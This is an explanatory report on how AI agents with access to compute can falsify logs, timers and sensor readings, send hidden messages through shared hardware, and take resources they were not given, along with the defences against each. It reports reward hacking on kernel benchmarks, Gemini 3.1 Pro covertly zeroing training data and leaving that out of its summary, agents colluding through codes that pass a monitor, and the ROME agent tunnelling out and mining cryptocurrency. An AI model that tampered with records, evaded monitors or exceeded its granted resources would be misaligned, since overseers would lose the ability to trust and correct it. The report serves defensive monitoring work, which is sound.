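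Altered firmware is probably more dangerous than physical damage, even though physical damage is the only change in the table that can't be undone. A broken chip stops working and can be replaced, but altered firmware can keep affecting a server that appears healthy, even after repeated reinstalls of the operating system. Operators can reasonably let an agent adjust power caps on a live machine if the caps stay within fixed limits and the original settings are restored automatically. Engineers should review firmware and voltage changes before they take effect, as they did with AlphaEvolve's circuit design.

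## Can an agent falsify the logs and measurements used to check it?

An agent can falsify a record if it controls some of the software or hardware that the record passes through. People usually learn about a faulty driver or a hidden job from logs and readings, and most of these come from the machine the agent is working on. A record is only as trustworthy as the least protected layer that produces, carries or stores it. For example, an agent could edit the file that holds an accurate sensor's readings, or send false readings to a well-guarded archive.

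### Four records and the access that spoils them

| Record | How it comes about | Access that makes it unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark timer | A test program starts a clock, runs the code and stops the clock | Ordinary rights, if the code runs in the same process as the timer. Otherwise the tester's account or root |
| Process log | The kernel notes each program that starts, and a service writes the notes to a file | Root, or a driver inside the kernel. Ordinary rights are enough for a log inside the agent's own container |
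| Host sensor, such as a GPU's power reading | A circuit on the card takes the reading, which passes through firmware, driver and a monitoring program | Root, which can replace the driver or the monitoring program, or control of the firmware |
| External power meter | A meter in the rack measures the server's supply and sends readings to a database | Control of the meter, its network connection or the database. Root on the server is not enough |

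The timer is the easiest to falsify. Test programs often load the code they are testing into their own process because this is simple and adds little delay. The operating system does not protect one part of a process from another, so the tested code can alter the timer.

The external meter's readings are the hardest to falsify from the server, since no software there handles them. But many meters are small networked computers with their own firmware and passwords, so an agent could break into one over the network. If the agent's account can write to the database where the readings are stored, it can also change them there.

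### The AI CUDA Engineer

In early 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, an agent that wrote GPU kernels, tested them and built on the fastest. The company said the kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary PyTorch code.

Outsiders could not confirm the speedups that Sakana AI claimed for its agent. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) gives the company's explanation that the agent had found a memory flaw in the test code which, "in a number of cases, allowed it to avoid checking for correctness". In those cases, the speedup could have been false even if the timer was accurate, because a kernel that skips its calculation finishes early.

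Sakana apologised, repaired its test code and revised the paper. In the new version, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured an average speedup of 3.13 times on 200 tasks from the KernelBench benchmark. The average fell to 1.49 times when they left out the tasks with exploitable flaws. Some kernels had shown false speedups of 50 to 120 times. These figures come from a later run, so they don't measure how much of the original claim was false. The team's replacement benchmark varies the inputs and starting conditions and times each kernel in several ways.

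The original kernels were public by then, in an archive of about 30,000. A later study, *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026), had to screen them before comparing its own results with them. For each of 59 problems, the researchers took the fastest kernel that the archive listed as correct. If it gamed the test, they rejected it and checked the next fastest.

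A model can also learn during training to exploit gaps in what a timer measures. *CUDA-L1* (2025) reports that KernelBench timed only the GPU's main queue of work. A model in training learned to put work in other queues, which the timer didn't measure. The fix was to stop the timer only after every queue had finished.

### What METR found in 2025

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes more direct interference by OpenAI's o3. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. When asked to write a fast kernel, o3 wrote a program that returned an answer the scorer had already computed. The program also kept the scorer from measuring its real running time, so it seemed to take almost no time.

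METR found that o3 reward hacked in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a collection of software tasks. It did so more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, or in roughly 30% of runs. On one RE-Bench task, it reward hacked in every run. METR suspects the rate was higher because RE-Bench let the model read the whole scoring function, though the tasks were also harder and the software around the model was different.

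Instructions made little difference. METR added four different instructions to one task and ran o3 20 times with each. Telling it not to cheat barely changed the cheating rate, and it still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt described scientific research with real consequences. METR separately asked o3 ten times whether one of its plans followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. These are small samples from single tasks, but they are a good reason not to rely on a prompt instruction to protect a timer.

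To find the cheating, METR looked for suspiciously high scores on RE-Bench and had another model read the HCAST transcripts. People then reviewed the flagged runs. When METR compared the two methods on an older model's runs, both caught the same two cases, the transcript reader alone caught two more, and the score check alone caught one more.

METR removes any successful cheating it finds from its published results. It advises developers to fix the scoring code rather than punish a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, because punishment may teach the model to cheat less visibly.

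### Newer measurements

The problem has continued in 2026. NVIDIA researchers used agents to write kernels for a new benchmark and flagged 14.5% of the submissions for reward hacking (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026, *SOL-ExecBench*). Some of the flagged submissions had replaced the timing functions.

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for agents that work in a terminal. Current models could cheat on 323 of the tasks (16%) when given only the task description. The paper proposes automating the repairs, with one process looking for exploits and another fixing the tests.

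AISI, a British government institute that tests AI models, looked for cheating in its hacking tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models tested did so, and puts the rate for GPT-5.4 at 14.1%. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a test that a configuration error had made impossible. The model being tested ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. AISI also found that models often did not mention their cheating in their written reasoning and, when asked about it, called it wrong less than half the time, so a model's own account is also a weak record of what it did.

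These rates don't show whether models cheat more than they did in 2025, because one is measured per run, another per submission and another per task. AISI saw no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat.

The clearest effect on a published measurement comes from METR (2026), which tested GPT-5.6 Sol before the incident at Hugging Face. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that the model completes half the time. The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated cheating:

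| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours |

Excluding the attempts removed all the data for several long tasks, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR takes some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved, and says a sharp drop in visible misbehaviour in later models could mean they had learned to hide it.

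In nearly all of these cases, the agent interfered with software that ran close to its own code, and none involved a sensor's firmware or an external meter. Agents have had little reason to tamper with either while the test code was easier to manipulate.

### Putting the timer out of reach

NVIDIA's benchmark runs each submission in its own process, so one submission can't affect the next. It also checks before and after each run that nothing has replaced the timing functions, which implies that submitted code can reach them. The benchmark varies the inputs, uses a language model to check the code for suspicious patterns, and has people review any solution that might become a new baseline. It also forbids kernels from using several GPU queues at once, because agents hid work there. This rules out some legitimate optimisations too.

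*RealisticTritonBench* (2026) runs its timing and accuracy programs in separate processes that the generated kernel can't reach. They measure how quickly a complete AI system responds with the kernel installed, so work hidden in another queue either delays the response or makes the answer wrong. *CANN Bench* (2026), for Huawei's Ascend chips, credits a speedup only if it can validate the output and attribute the measured time to the submitted kernel.

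Running the timer in a separate process protects it from code with ordinary user rights, but an agent with root can alter any process on the machine. Timing an agent with root requires another computer, which sends the agent a task and measures how long the reply takes. That computer must also check the answer, because otherwise the agent could quickly return a wrong one.

Network delay distorts timing measurements, but repeating the calculation can make the delay negligible. If a calculation takes 0.06 milliseconds and the network adds 0.5 milliseconds, a single measurement is useless, but if the machine performs the calculation 10,000 times before it replies, the network accounts for less than 0.1% of the total time.

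### Logs that leave the machine

An agent with root can erase a log on its own server, but that access doesn't let it delete copies already sent to another server. Timing matters because the most valuable entries often show how the agent gained root. The agent may be able to delete those entries if the server sends its log only every five minutes, but if the server sends each entry as it writes it, they have probably left before the agent gains root.

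The receiving machine should be append-only, meaning senders can add entries but can't change or delete old ones. It needs its own administrators and passwords, so that a stolen cluster credential doesn't also give access to the log server. An agent with root access can still stop the logs from being sent, so the receiver should raise an alarm if entries stop arriving.

According to Wijk and colleagues, some of the agents at OpenAI realised in July that they could edit or delete the logs inside their containers, but correctly concluded that these were not the authoritative record. OpenAI says the tampering attempts it observed did not alter the logs its graders and monitors saw. However, agents did get false command results into some transcripts because they controlled the software that produced those results.

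### A small hash chain

Hash chains help people detect changes to a stored log. A hash function turns any data into a number of fixed length, and a small change to the data gives a different number. In a chain, each entry's hash also depends on the previous entry's hash.

Suppose a server records a GPU's power draw once a minute. In this toy version, each new hash is the last three digits of

7 × previous hash + reading

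and the chain starts from 1. The first hash is 7 × 1 + 310 = 317. The second is 7 × 317 + 305 = 2,524, which leaves 524. In the third minute the GPU runs a job that nobody authorised, and its power draw jumps to 690 W. The agent later changes that reading to 310 W.

| Minute | True reading | True hash | Altered reading | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 310 W | 317 | 310 W | 317 |
| 2 | 305 W | 524 | 305 W | 524 |
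| 3 | 690 W | 358 | 310 W | 978 |
| 4 | 300 W | 806 | 300 W | 146 |

If the agent changes only the reading, anyone who recalculates the hash gets 978 instead of the logged 358. If the agent also replaces the last two hashes, the log is consistent again, and checking the chain alone won't detect the change. But if another machine received the original final hash, 806, at the end of minute 4, that copy won't match the 146 now in the log.

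The copy protects only the log entries that came before it. If the other machine last received a hash at the end of minute 2, it holds 524, which matches both versions of the log, so the agent can rewrite or delete minutes 3 and 4 without causing a mismatch. Sending hashes more often leaves less of the log that an agent can still change.

Now suppose the agent controls the driver and makes it report 310 W in minute 3. The log then holds the altered readings and the recalculated hashes from the start, the other machine receives 146, and every check succeeds. The chain proves that nobody changed the log afterwards, but the reading was already false when it was recorded.

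A three-digit hash is also far too short, so an agent could restore the final hash of 806 by changing the fourth reading to 960 W. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs and is designed to make such a match impractical to find.

An accurate log can still mislead. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) placed models in a simulated AI company whose team planned a training run that the agent had objected to. In one simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced data that the training depended on with zeros. The logs recorded success, which was true only in the sense that the training had finished normally. The model left the change out of its summary and admitted it only when questioned directly.

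Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered covertly in 11 of 20 runs, while the other 11 models did so in one of 220 runs between them. The researchers had searched for scenarios that would produce such failures, and Gemini often remarked that it might be in a test, so the rate is weak evidence about ordinary use. In the run with the zeros, the training job never checked that the file it loaded matched the approved one. A hash would have helped, but only if someone had applied it to the data instead of the log.

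### Readings that do not share a path

The best protection against data falsified at the source is a second reading that reaches people by a different route. Two monitoring programs that both get the GPU's power draw from its driver are not independent, because one altered driver would give both of them false readings.

Suppose the driver on a server with eight GPUs reports that each GPU is idling at 100 W. If the rest of the server uses about 1,500 W, an external meter should show roughly 2,300 W. If it shows 7,100 W, then 4,800 W is unexplained. The cause could be a hidden job, a faulty sensor or a badly calibrated meter, but the operator should investigate. A hidden job that drew only 100 W would probably go unnoticed, because the power used by fans and processors can easily vary by more than that.

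The second reading can also be a calculation. Lin, Modi and colleagues estimate the shortest time in which a chip could possibly do a given piece of work:

minimum time = the larger of (operations ÷ operations per second) and (bytes moved ÷ bytes per second)

One kernel in the benchmark has to perform about 54 billion operations and move 126 MB of data. On an NVIDIA B200, moving the data takes at least about 0.016 milliseconds and the arithmetic at least about 0.06, so the longer of the two sets the minimum run time. If the reported time is 0.01 milliseconds, the kernel skipped work, the timer was wrong, or the estimate was wrong. The benchmark flags any such result for an audit. The estimate doesn't account for the values in the data, so a legitimate kernel can occasionally beat it by using a shortcut those values allow.

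This check catches only impossible claims. If the kernel takes 0.2 milliseconds, an agent could report 0.1 without raising suspicion. The false speedups of 2025 were often implausibly large, which made them easier to find, but a more careful agent could choose a believable number.

### The cost of watching from outside

Moving every monitor off the host would lose most of the detail. Usually, only software on the server can identify which program opened a file or asked the GPU for memory. A power meter that takes one reading a second would average over almost 17,000 runs of the 0.06-millisecond kernel. It could show that a server was busy when it should have been idle, but not what the server was doing.

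Sending detailed logs to another server takes bandwidth and storage. A busy server that produces 10,000 log entries a second, each 200 bytes long, would send 2 MB a second, or about 173 GB a day. A cluster of 1,000 such servers would send about 173 TB a day. The copies may also contain passwords and private data, which makes the log server a target too.

Delay limits what a monitor can prevent. A server that sends log entries without waiting for a reply loses little speed, but the action is over by the time anyone reads the warning. The server could instead wait for the log machine to confirm each entry before acting. But if the server produces 10,000 entries per second and each confirmation takes half a millisecond, confirming them one at a time would take five seconds for every second of work.

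That rules out confirmation only for routine events. A server may load a new driver or change a power limit only a few times a day, and nobody would notice a half-millisecond delay each time. Operators could require confirmation for those changes, send other events as they happen, and keep the full detail on the server for a limited time.

Some monitors can also run on the agent's machine but outside its control. A hypervisor can record a virtual machine's network traffic and disk use even if the agent has root inside it, and some designs add dedicated monitoring cores to the chip. Both record more detail than a power meter, but the hypervisor's records are unreliable if the agent breaks out of its virtual machine. Operators therefore need at least one crude measurement, such as the rack's power draw, from equipment that shares no passwords with the cluster.

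## Can agents send hidden messages through shared hardware?

Agents can send hidden messages through shared hardware if they run on the same machine or on closely connected chips. Two programs can pass messages by making each other's work slightly faster or slower, and a log of their commands may show only ordinary calculations. Security researchers have measured many such channels using programs they wrote themselves. AI agents also used one in a test that OpenAI reported in October 2026.

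### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be sure it can't pass the data to the program's owner. A leak is harder for the customer to notice than wrong results because it usually leaves no sign.

Lampson listed several ways the program could leak data. It could write the data to a file that the owner can read, or encode a few bits in the customer's bill. It could also vary how heavily it used the disk, and another program running at the same time could detect the resulting changes in the machine's speed. Lampson used the term "covert channel" only for cases like the last one.

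Later researchers widened the term and divided covert channels into two kinds. In a storage channel, the sender changes something that the receiver can read afterwards, such as whether a file exists. In a timing channel, the sender encodes the message in when something happens "rather than what" (Shmatikov, *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*).

Operating systems deal with storage channels much better than with timing channels. Ge, Chothia and colleagues (2018), in *Time Protection*, cite a mathematical proof that seL4, a small operating-system kernel, has no storage channels in any part of the machine that it handles. They thought the methods of the time could not produce a similar proof for timing channels. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) describes work towards such a proof, which has to describe the hardware mathematically as well as the software.

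### Why cooperation makes it easier

An eavesdropper can use only the signal its victim happens to give off. The victim works at its own pace, may do the calculation of interest only once, and has no reason to make it easy to detect. A cooperating sender can choose the strongest effect available, keep to an agreed rhythm, and repeat anything that gets lost. Ge and colleagues therefore treat cooperation as the worst case for how much information a channel can carry.

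*A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much one GPU's activity delayed another when the two did unrelated work but shared a server's main memory. A program designed to cause delays slowed the other GPU's memory reads by about 80 nanoseconds, while an ordinary language model slowed them by about 6. Averaging many readings can make up for a weak signal, but a signal about 13 times weaker needs about 180 times as many readings.

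Two cooperating programs could send 20 bits a second over this channel with almost no errors. An eavesdropper could estimate the length of a language model's replies, but the complete attack worked in only six of nine attempts with the larger models. It also failed when requests came less than about a second apart.

### How much a noisy channel can carry

Noise slows a sender down without stopping it. Lampson pointed out that a suitable code can get a message through reliably however small the effect is, provided it isn't zero. Information theory gives the maximum rate. Suppose the sender transmits r symbols a second, each a 0 or a 1, and the receiver misreads each one with probability p. If the errors are independent and both symbols are equally easy to misread, the channel's capacity in bits a second is

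C = r(1 − H(p))

where

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H(p) is the share of the capacity lost to errors. It is 0 when there are no errors. When p is 0.5, the receiver can do no better than guess, so H(p) is 1 and the capacity is zero.

With 1,000 symbols a second and p = 0.1, H(p) is about 0.469 and the capacity is about 531 bits a second. Misreading a tenth of the symbols reduces the capacity by nearly half because the receiver doesn't know which symbols are wrong.

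At 531 bits a second, a 256-bit encryption key takes about half a second to send, while a one-terabyte file of model weights (8 trillion bits) takes about 477 years. Limiting a channel's bandwidth can therefore protect large secrets but does little for small ones. An operator would have to limit the channel to about one bit every 34 hours to make the key take a year to send. A single bit could have conveyed the "GO" that one agent posted during the attack on Hugging Face, if the other agents already knew what the bit meant.

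The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, relies on this difference in *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, a proposal for checking what a hostile state does in its data centres. The proposal tolerates low leakage rates because this makes the defences much cheaper. A few kilobits a second is too slow for the usual way of training one model across many machines, which must constantly exchange large updates. The compromise is sensible for catching secret training, but it would not protect a password, which is small enough to leak at that rate.

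### Measured rates

The fastest channels are inside a single chip, where two programs compete for the same circuits. *On Abnormal Execution Timing of Conditional Jump Instructions* (2026) and *Demoting Security via Exploitation of Cache Demote Operation* (2025) both report millions of bits a second on CPUs. *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks* (Han and Talbot, 2026) reports a faster channel on GPUs. Its rate rose with each generation of NVIDIA chips tested, from 20 million bits a second on the V100 to 44 million on the H100.

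At 44 million bits a second, a covert channel would take about two days to send a terabyte. Large size alone therefore doesn't protect model weights, and someone has to limit the channel's rate. The channel would only carry the weights to another program on the same GPU, though, and that program would still need a way to get them off the machine.

Channels between chips are generally slower. *Beyond the Bridge* (2024) and *NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, 2025) both report sending tens of thousands of bits a second over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. Song and colleagues, whose GPUs had no such connection, sent tens of bits a second.

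A covert channel can also cross a boundary meant to isolate users. Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026), in *PAGE404*, sent messages between partitions created with Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which divides one NVIDIA GPU among several users. They found that the partitions still shared some hardware counters and a driver. NVIDIA told them it did not consider this a security issue, because the leakage was coarse and customers who distrust each other do not share NVLink. The researchers reply that their attack doesn't need a shared NVLink.

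Heat is among the slowest carriers of hidden messages. *Thermal-Aware 3D Design for Side-Channel Information Leakage* (2025) cites earlier experiments that used the temperature of processor cores. Channels that use power management vary the most in speed, according to the survey *Do Not Trust Power Management* (2024). One reason is that a program can change the clock frequency much faster by controlling it directly than by varying its workload. An agent allowed to tune power settings could therefore also gain a faster covert channel.

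| Shared hardware | Test conditions and year | Bits a second | Errors | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU core | Timing of branch instructions, 2026 | 16.14 million | 4.54% | *On Abnormal Execution Timing of Conditional Jump Instructions* |
| CPU cache | No error correction, 2025 | 2.85 million | 0.018% | *Demoting Security via Exploitation of Cache Demote Operation* |
| One GPU | Two processes on an H100, 2026 | 44 million | – | Han and Talbot |
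| One partitioned GPU | Separate MIG partitions on a GH200, 2026 | About 8,500 | 1.5% | Nazaraliyev and colleagues |
| Link between GPUs | NVLink on P100 and V100 systems, 2025 | 70,590 | 4.78% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Link between GPUs | NVLink between two V100s, 2024 | 45,500 | 3.22% | *Beyond the Bridge* |
| Server's main memory | Separate GPUs without NVLink, 2026 | 20 to 50 | 0–2% | Song and colleagues |
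| Power management | Survey of several methods, 2024 | From a few bits to several megabytes | Varies | *Do Not Trust Power Management* |
| Heat | Processor cores under strict partitioning, cited in 2025 | Up to 12.5 | – | *Thermal-Aware 3D Design for Side-Channel Information Leakage* |

These figures come from programs that experts wrote to send hidden messages, often on machines with little else to do, so the messages would probably travel more slowly on a busy server. Sending symbols faster doesn't always help much. When Song and colleagues doubled their rate from 50 to 100 symbols a second, errors rose from 0.5% to about 9%. By the capacity formula, the useful rate increased only from about 48 to 56 bits a second.

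### Have AI agents used such a channel?

In a large security exercise, OpenAI asked agents to look for gaps in the systems that isolated them. Huxiu's *Agent是关不住的* (2026), a Chinese article about OpenAI's report on the exercise, describes two agents in separate small virtual machines on the same physical computer. They had no network connection or shared files, but one sent information to the other through the state of the processor's cache. In another test, two agents communicated through the changing load on a storage device. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* also reports the cache channel.

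According to Huxiu, OpenAI gave the agents source code, configurations and information about vulnerabilities, and the exercise used hundreds of billions of tokens, the pieces of text that models process. The resulting channels were slow. The exercise is good evidence that current agents can build a hardware covert channel, but not that they would do so without being asked.

In the summer of 2026, agents at OpenAI communicated without permission by using an ordinary package service as a message board. In early July, OpenAI restricted the requests they could make to the service, and agents then put their messages in folder names. This was a storage channel of the kind Lampson described, and using it did not require measuring the hardware.

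This order makes sense because a shared service is faster and more reliable than a cache, and any agent that can reach the service can read the messages. A hardware channel usually reaches only agents on the same machine, and two particular agents in a large cluster may never share a machine unless someone who controls the scheduler puts them together. Agents outside the exercise had easier options, so it is not very reassuring that they seem to have left hardware channels alone. The agents in the exercise had no network or shared files to use instead.

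### Can models agree on a code?

A channel is useless unless the sender and receiver interpret its signals the same way. Agents built on the same model could set up a shared code by leaving each other instructions beforehand, but some models can also develop one as they communicate.

In *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026), pairs of models played a repeated game. The sender knew which of four network connections was malicious and had been told to keep this confidential. It wrote a summary of a public report, and the receiver then chose a connection to block. A third model checked each summary for hidden or forbidden content. Afterwards both players learned whether the choice was right.

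After 60 rounds, pairs of GPT-5.6 Sol agents identified the connection 98.8% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The checker approved all of their final summaries. When the researchers removed the receiver's memory of earlier rounds, its accuracy on the same summaries fell to about 26%. The wording contained the information, but only a reader with experience of that sender could use it.

A separate part of the study found that copies of a model may agree on some things before they communicate. When the researchers asked Sol to match four numbers with four descriptions of the weather, senders and receivers favoured the same order. Without any practice, a new receiver could read messages from a sender that used this order.

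The study has several limits. Identifying one of four equally likely values conveys two bits, so sending a 256-bit key would take at least 128 messages. The players got feedback after every round, and the game rewarded them for sharing the fact that the sender was supposed to withhold. Weaker models did much worse. GPT-5.6 Luna's messages left the receiver near chance, and the checker rejected nearly all of Claude Sonnet 5's final messages. The experiment used text, where every symbol arrives intact. On shared hardware, the agents would also have to agree on timing and cope with noise.

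Paraphrasing the messages helped only partly. When another model paraphrased the final summaries, accuracy fell from 98.8% to 45%. But in three games with paraphrasing from the start, the players adapted and reached accuracies between 75% and 87.5%. Some of the paraphrases also changed the facts, which would be a serious problem in real work.

### Separating the hardware

Lampson's simplest rule for confining a program was that it should not call any other program, which he admitted was "quite impractical". Nearly all later remedies give up some of the machine's capacity to get closer to that rule. They are worth the lost capacity only after an operator has blocked easier ways to communicate. Ge and colleagues note that programs in a public cloud can communicate over the internet, so there is little point in blocking a cache channel between them.

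Giving each agent its own physical machine removes most of the shared hardware, although the machines may still share a network, storage and a power supply. It also wastes capacity, since an agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model's reply would leave its processor mostly unused. Separating only the GPUs is cheaper but may not be enough, as the experiment with shared main memory showed. Putting the two users on separate memory controllers, the circuits that manage access to main memory, helped in that experiment. One GPU's activity delayed the other's reads by 336 nanoseconds with a shared controller and by 0.3 nanoseconds with separate controllers.

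Dividing a GPU also reduces its usable capacity. According to *C2CServe* (2026), NVIDIA's GH200 can run as one GPU with 96 GB of fast memory or as seven partitions with 12 GB each. Together, the seven partitions use only 84 GB and 112 of the chip's 132 processing blocks. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 GB for its weights in a common format, so without further measures it doesn't fit in the fast memory of even an undivided chip.

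A partition also separates only the parts that its designers thought to divide. *PAGE404* is one example. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) reports another, in which MIG partitions shared a table that the GPU uses to look up memory addresses. Sharing that table was enough to create a covert channel.

### Dividing time and clearing what remains

Programs can also take turns on the same hardware. This prevents them from slowing each other down directly, but between turns the system still has to clear the traces each program leaves in the caches.

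Ge and colleagues added such a scheme to seL4. It empties the small caches whenever the processor switches between programs that must not communicate, and gives each program its own share of the large caches, which take longer to empty. It also makes every switch last as long as the slowest possible one. Otherwise a sender could vary how much data it left to clear, and the receiver could read a message from the length of the delay.

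The scheme adds fairly little overhead. Emptying the small caches took at most 27 microseconds on an Intel processor, well under 1% of a typical turn of 10 to 100 milliseconds. Dividing the large caches slowed most test programs by less than 2%. The capacity of a channel through the kernel itself fell from 395 bits a second to about 0.3, which the researchers call closed or negligible. However, a sender who could use all of the remaining capacity could transmit a 256-bit key in about 14 minutes. Another channel stayed open on the Intel chip, probably because of a circuit that fetches data in advance.

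The bigger drawback comes from the connection between the processor and main memory, which the scheme can't divide. To keep two programs from communicating through it, the operator must never run them at the same time, even on different cores. On a server with dozens of cores, many could sit idle while a small job ran.

New hardware could clear its own state more reliably. *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning* (2022) tested a new processor instruction that does this on an open-source chip design. The instruction consistently closed every channel only when it erased all of the core's hidden state, not just the components known to be vulnerable. This reduced performance by only 2.1% when the processor switched programs every millisecond. However, existing servers can't add the instruction, and it doesn't clear anything outside the core.

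### Limiting and detecting what gets through

Lampson also proposed making a program's load on the machine follow a pattern chosen by the customer, by slowing the program down or adding unnecessary disk activity. He noted that accepting some leakage and limiting its rate would take fewer resources. *AgenticOS* (2026), an operating system design for agents, limits the rate of leakage. It holds outgoing requests and releases them in batches at fixed times, pads outputs to standard sizes and limits how much each agent may send. Its designers say that covert channels can't be completely eliminated.

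Batching delays each request by half a second on average if the system releases requests once a second. An agent could still send one bit per batch by making or withholding a request, enough to send a 256-bit key in a little over four minutes. Longer intervals reduce this rate but slow down the agent's other work. These measures apply only to the agent's requests and outputs, so two agents on one processor could still signal through its cache.

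Restricting measurement tools gives only limited protection. Zhang and colleagues used NVLink's traffic counters to identify which of 50 animated characters another user was rendering. With one reading a second, they scored over 40%, compared with 2% for guessing. With the counters blocked, they still scored over 83% by timing their own transfers. Removing precise clocks would make timing harder, but ordinary programs need clocks too, and a program can build a substitute. All of these restrictions would be less effective if the sender were cooperating.

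Operators can look for unusual activity, though a better channel may produce less of it. *Exploiting Decompression Latency for Covert Channels in Inter-Line-Compressed LLCs* (2026) describes a channel through a CPU cache that compresses its data. In tests, the channel sent data 13 times as fast as a standard method with less than 1% as many cache misses per bit, so an alarm based on cache misses would have much less to detect.

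Monitoring the agents' behaviour is another option. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (2026) argues that a monitor that reads only the messages can't detect some codes better than chance. It proposes replacing the suspected partner with an outsider in the same role. If the partner responds to a message's wording in a way the outsider doesn't, the sender and the partner probably share a code. This requires running the task again with another agent, which is easier in a test than in live use.

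*Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) argues that there is always some rate of hidden communication low enough to escape any test based on outside observation. It recommends that detector developers report how much hidden communication could pass unnoticed, instead of a single score against a fixed method of hiding messages.

Because even a slow channel can carry a key, operators should also make a stolen key less useful. If a system replaces a 256-bit key every hour, a channel must carry at least about 0.07 bits a second to deliver the whole key before it expires. Keeping the key away from the agent is better still. Neither measure prevents two agents from sending each other a one-bit signal to act.

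## Would an agent take computing resources it was not given?

At least one agent appears to have taken computing resources it was not given. While a team linked to Alibaba was training its ROME model, the agent used some of the team's GPUs to mine cryptocurrency without being asked. In tests, some agents also start many more copies of themselves than their task needs. It is less clear whether agents take computing power for a purpose or repeat habits that training happened to reward.

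### How a scheduler shares out a cluster

A cluster scheduler chooses between jobs using a few settings. A quota limits how much a team may use at once, and a priority determines which waiting job goes first. Preemption lets the scheduler stop a running job to make room for a more urgent one, and the stopped job loses any unsaved work. Programs submit jobs through service accounts, which belong to software instead of people. An agent usually has a service account, and the account's permissions determine which of these settings the agent can change.

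Suppose all 100 GPUs in a cluster are busy and an agent's account has a quota of 10. If the account is allowed to set priorities, the agent can move its jobs ahead of everyone else's, but it still gets only 10 GPUs. If the account is allowed to edit quotas as well, the agent can raise its own limit to 100 and have the scheduler stop every other job. With permission to create accounts, it could run jobs in another team's name, and the records would attribute the usage to the wrong people. The agents that became administrators of OpenAI's cluster in July 2026 had this kind of authority.

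An agent could take extra computing resources without breaking in. The scheduler carries out valid requests from a valid account, so security software may not raise an alarm. Accounts often have more permissions than they need, because a job fails at once if a permission is missing, while an unnecessary one causes no trouble until somebody misuses it.

### What happened with ROME

*Let It Flow*, the paper that introduced ROME, describes the incident. ROME was being trained with reinforcement learning, which makes the behaviour in a model's successful attempts at tasks more likely. The team had selected about 2,000 tasks of moderate difficulty. The agent worked on each one in a sandbox and earned a reward only if the result passed every test.

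Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic probed the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining, which uses computing power to earn digital money. The team first suspected a badly configured network or an outside attacker, but the violations kept returning at irregular times over several training runs. The team then compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records and found that the suspicious traffic consistently matched episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. According to the logs, the agent had started the steps that led to this traffic.

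In one case, the agent opened a reverse SSH tunnel from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. A reverse tunnel is an outgoing connection that lets the outside computer reach back in, so it gets around a firewall that blocks only incoming traffic. The agent also diverted GPUs from training to cryptocurrency mining, which raised the team's costs.

According to the paper, no prompt requested a tunnel or mining, and the tasks required neither. It calls both "instrumental side effects" of tool use under reinforcement learning. That phrase combines two different explanations, because an instrumental act serves a goal and a side effect does not. Mining could not help the agent pass a test, and the paper does not name another goal that mining served.

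The team responded mainly with new training data. It built ordinary tasks that contained traps, such as a malicious file or a tempting chance to edit protected system files, and produced example solutions that avoided the traps. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that the team also tightened the model's restrictions.

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) considers a check that compares each destination an agent's tools record with a list of approved destinations. This check would have flagged the tunnel if the agent had opened it with a tool that records destinations, but not if it had used an ordinary command line. It would also have missed the mining unless the agent had reached the GPUs through a recorded tool. A firewall monitors the traffic however the agent creates it, which is probably why the firewall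 detected the activity first.

### What the paper leaves open

The paper's two-paragraph account of the incident omits how many episodes involved mining, how many GPUs the agent used and for how long, and who would have received the money. It includes none of the agent's commands or reasoning. Mining software pays into a particular account, so the agent must have found one, created one, or run software that already contained one. If the software already contained one, the agent might have installed a package with a hidden miner, and the logs would still show the agent starting the steps that led to the traffic. The team may have ruled this out with records it did not publish.

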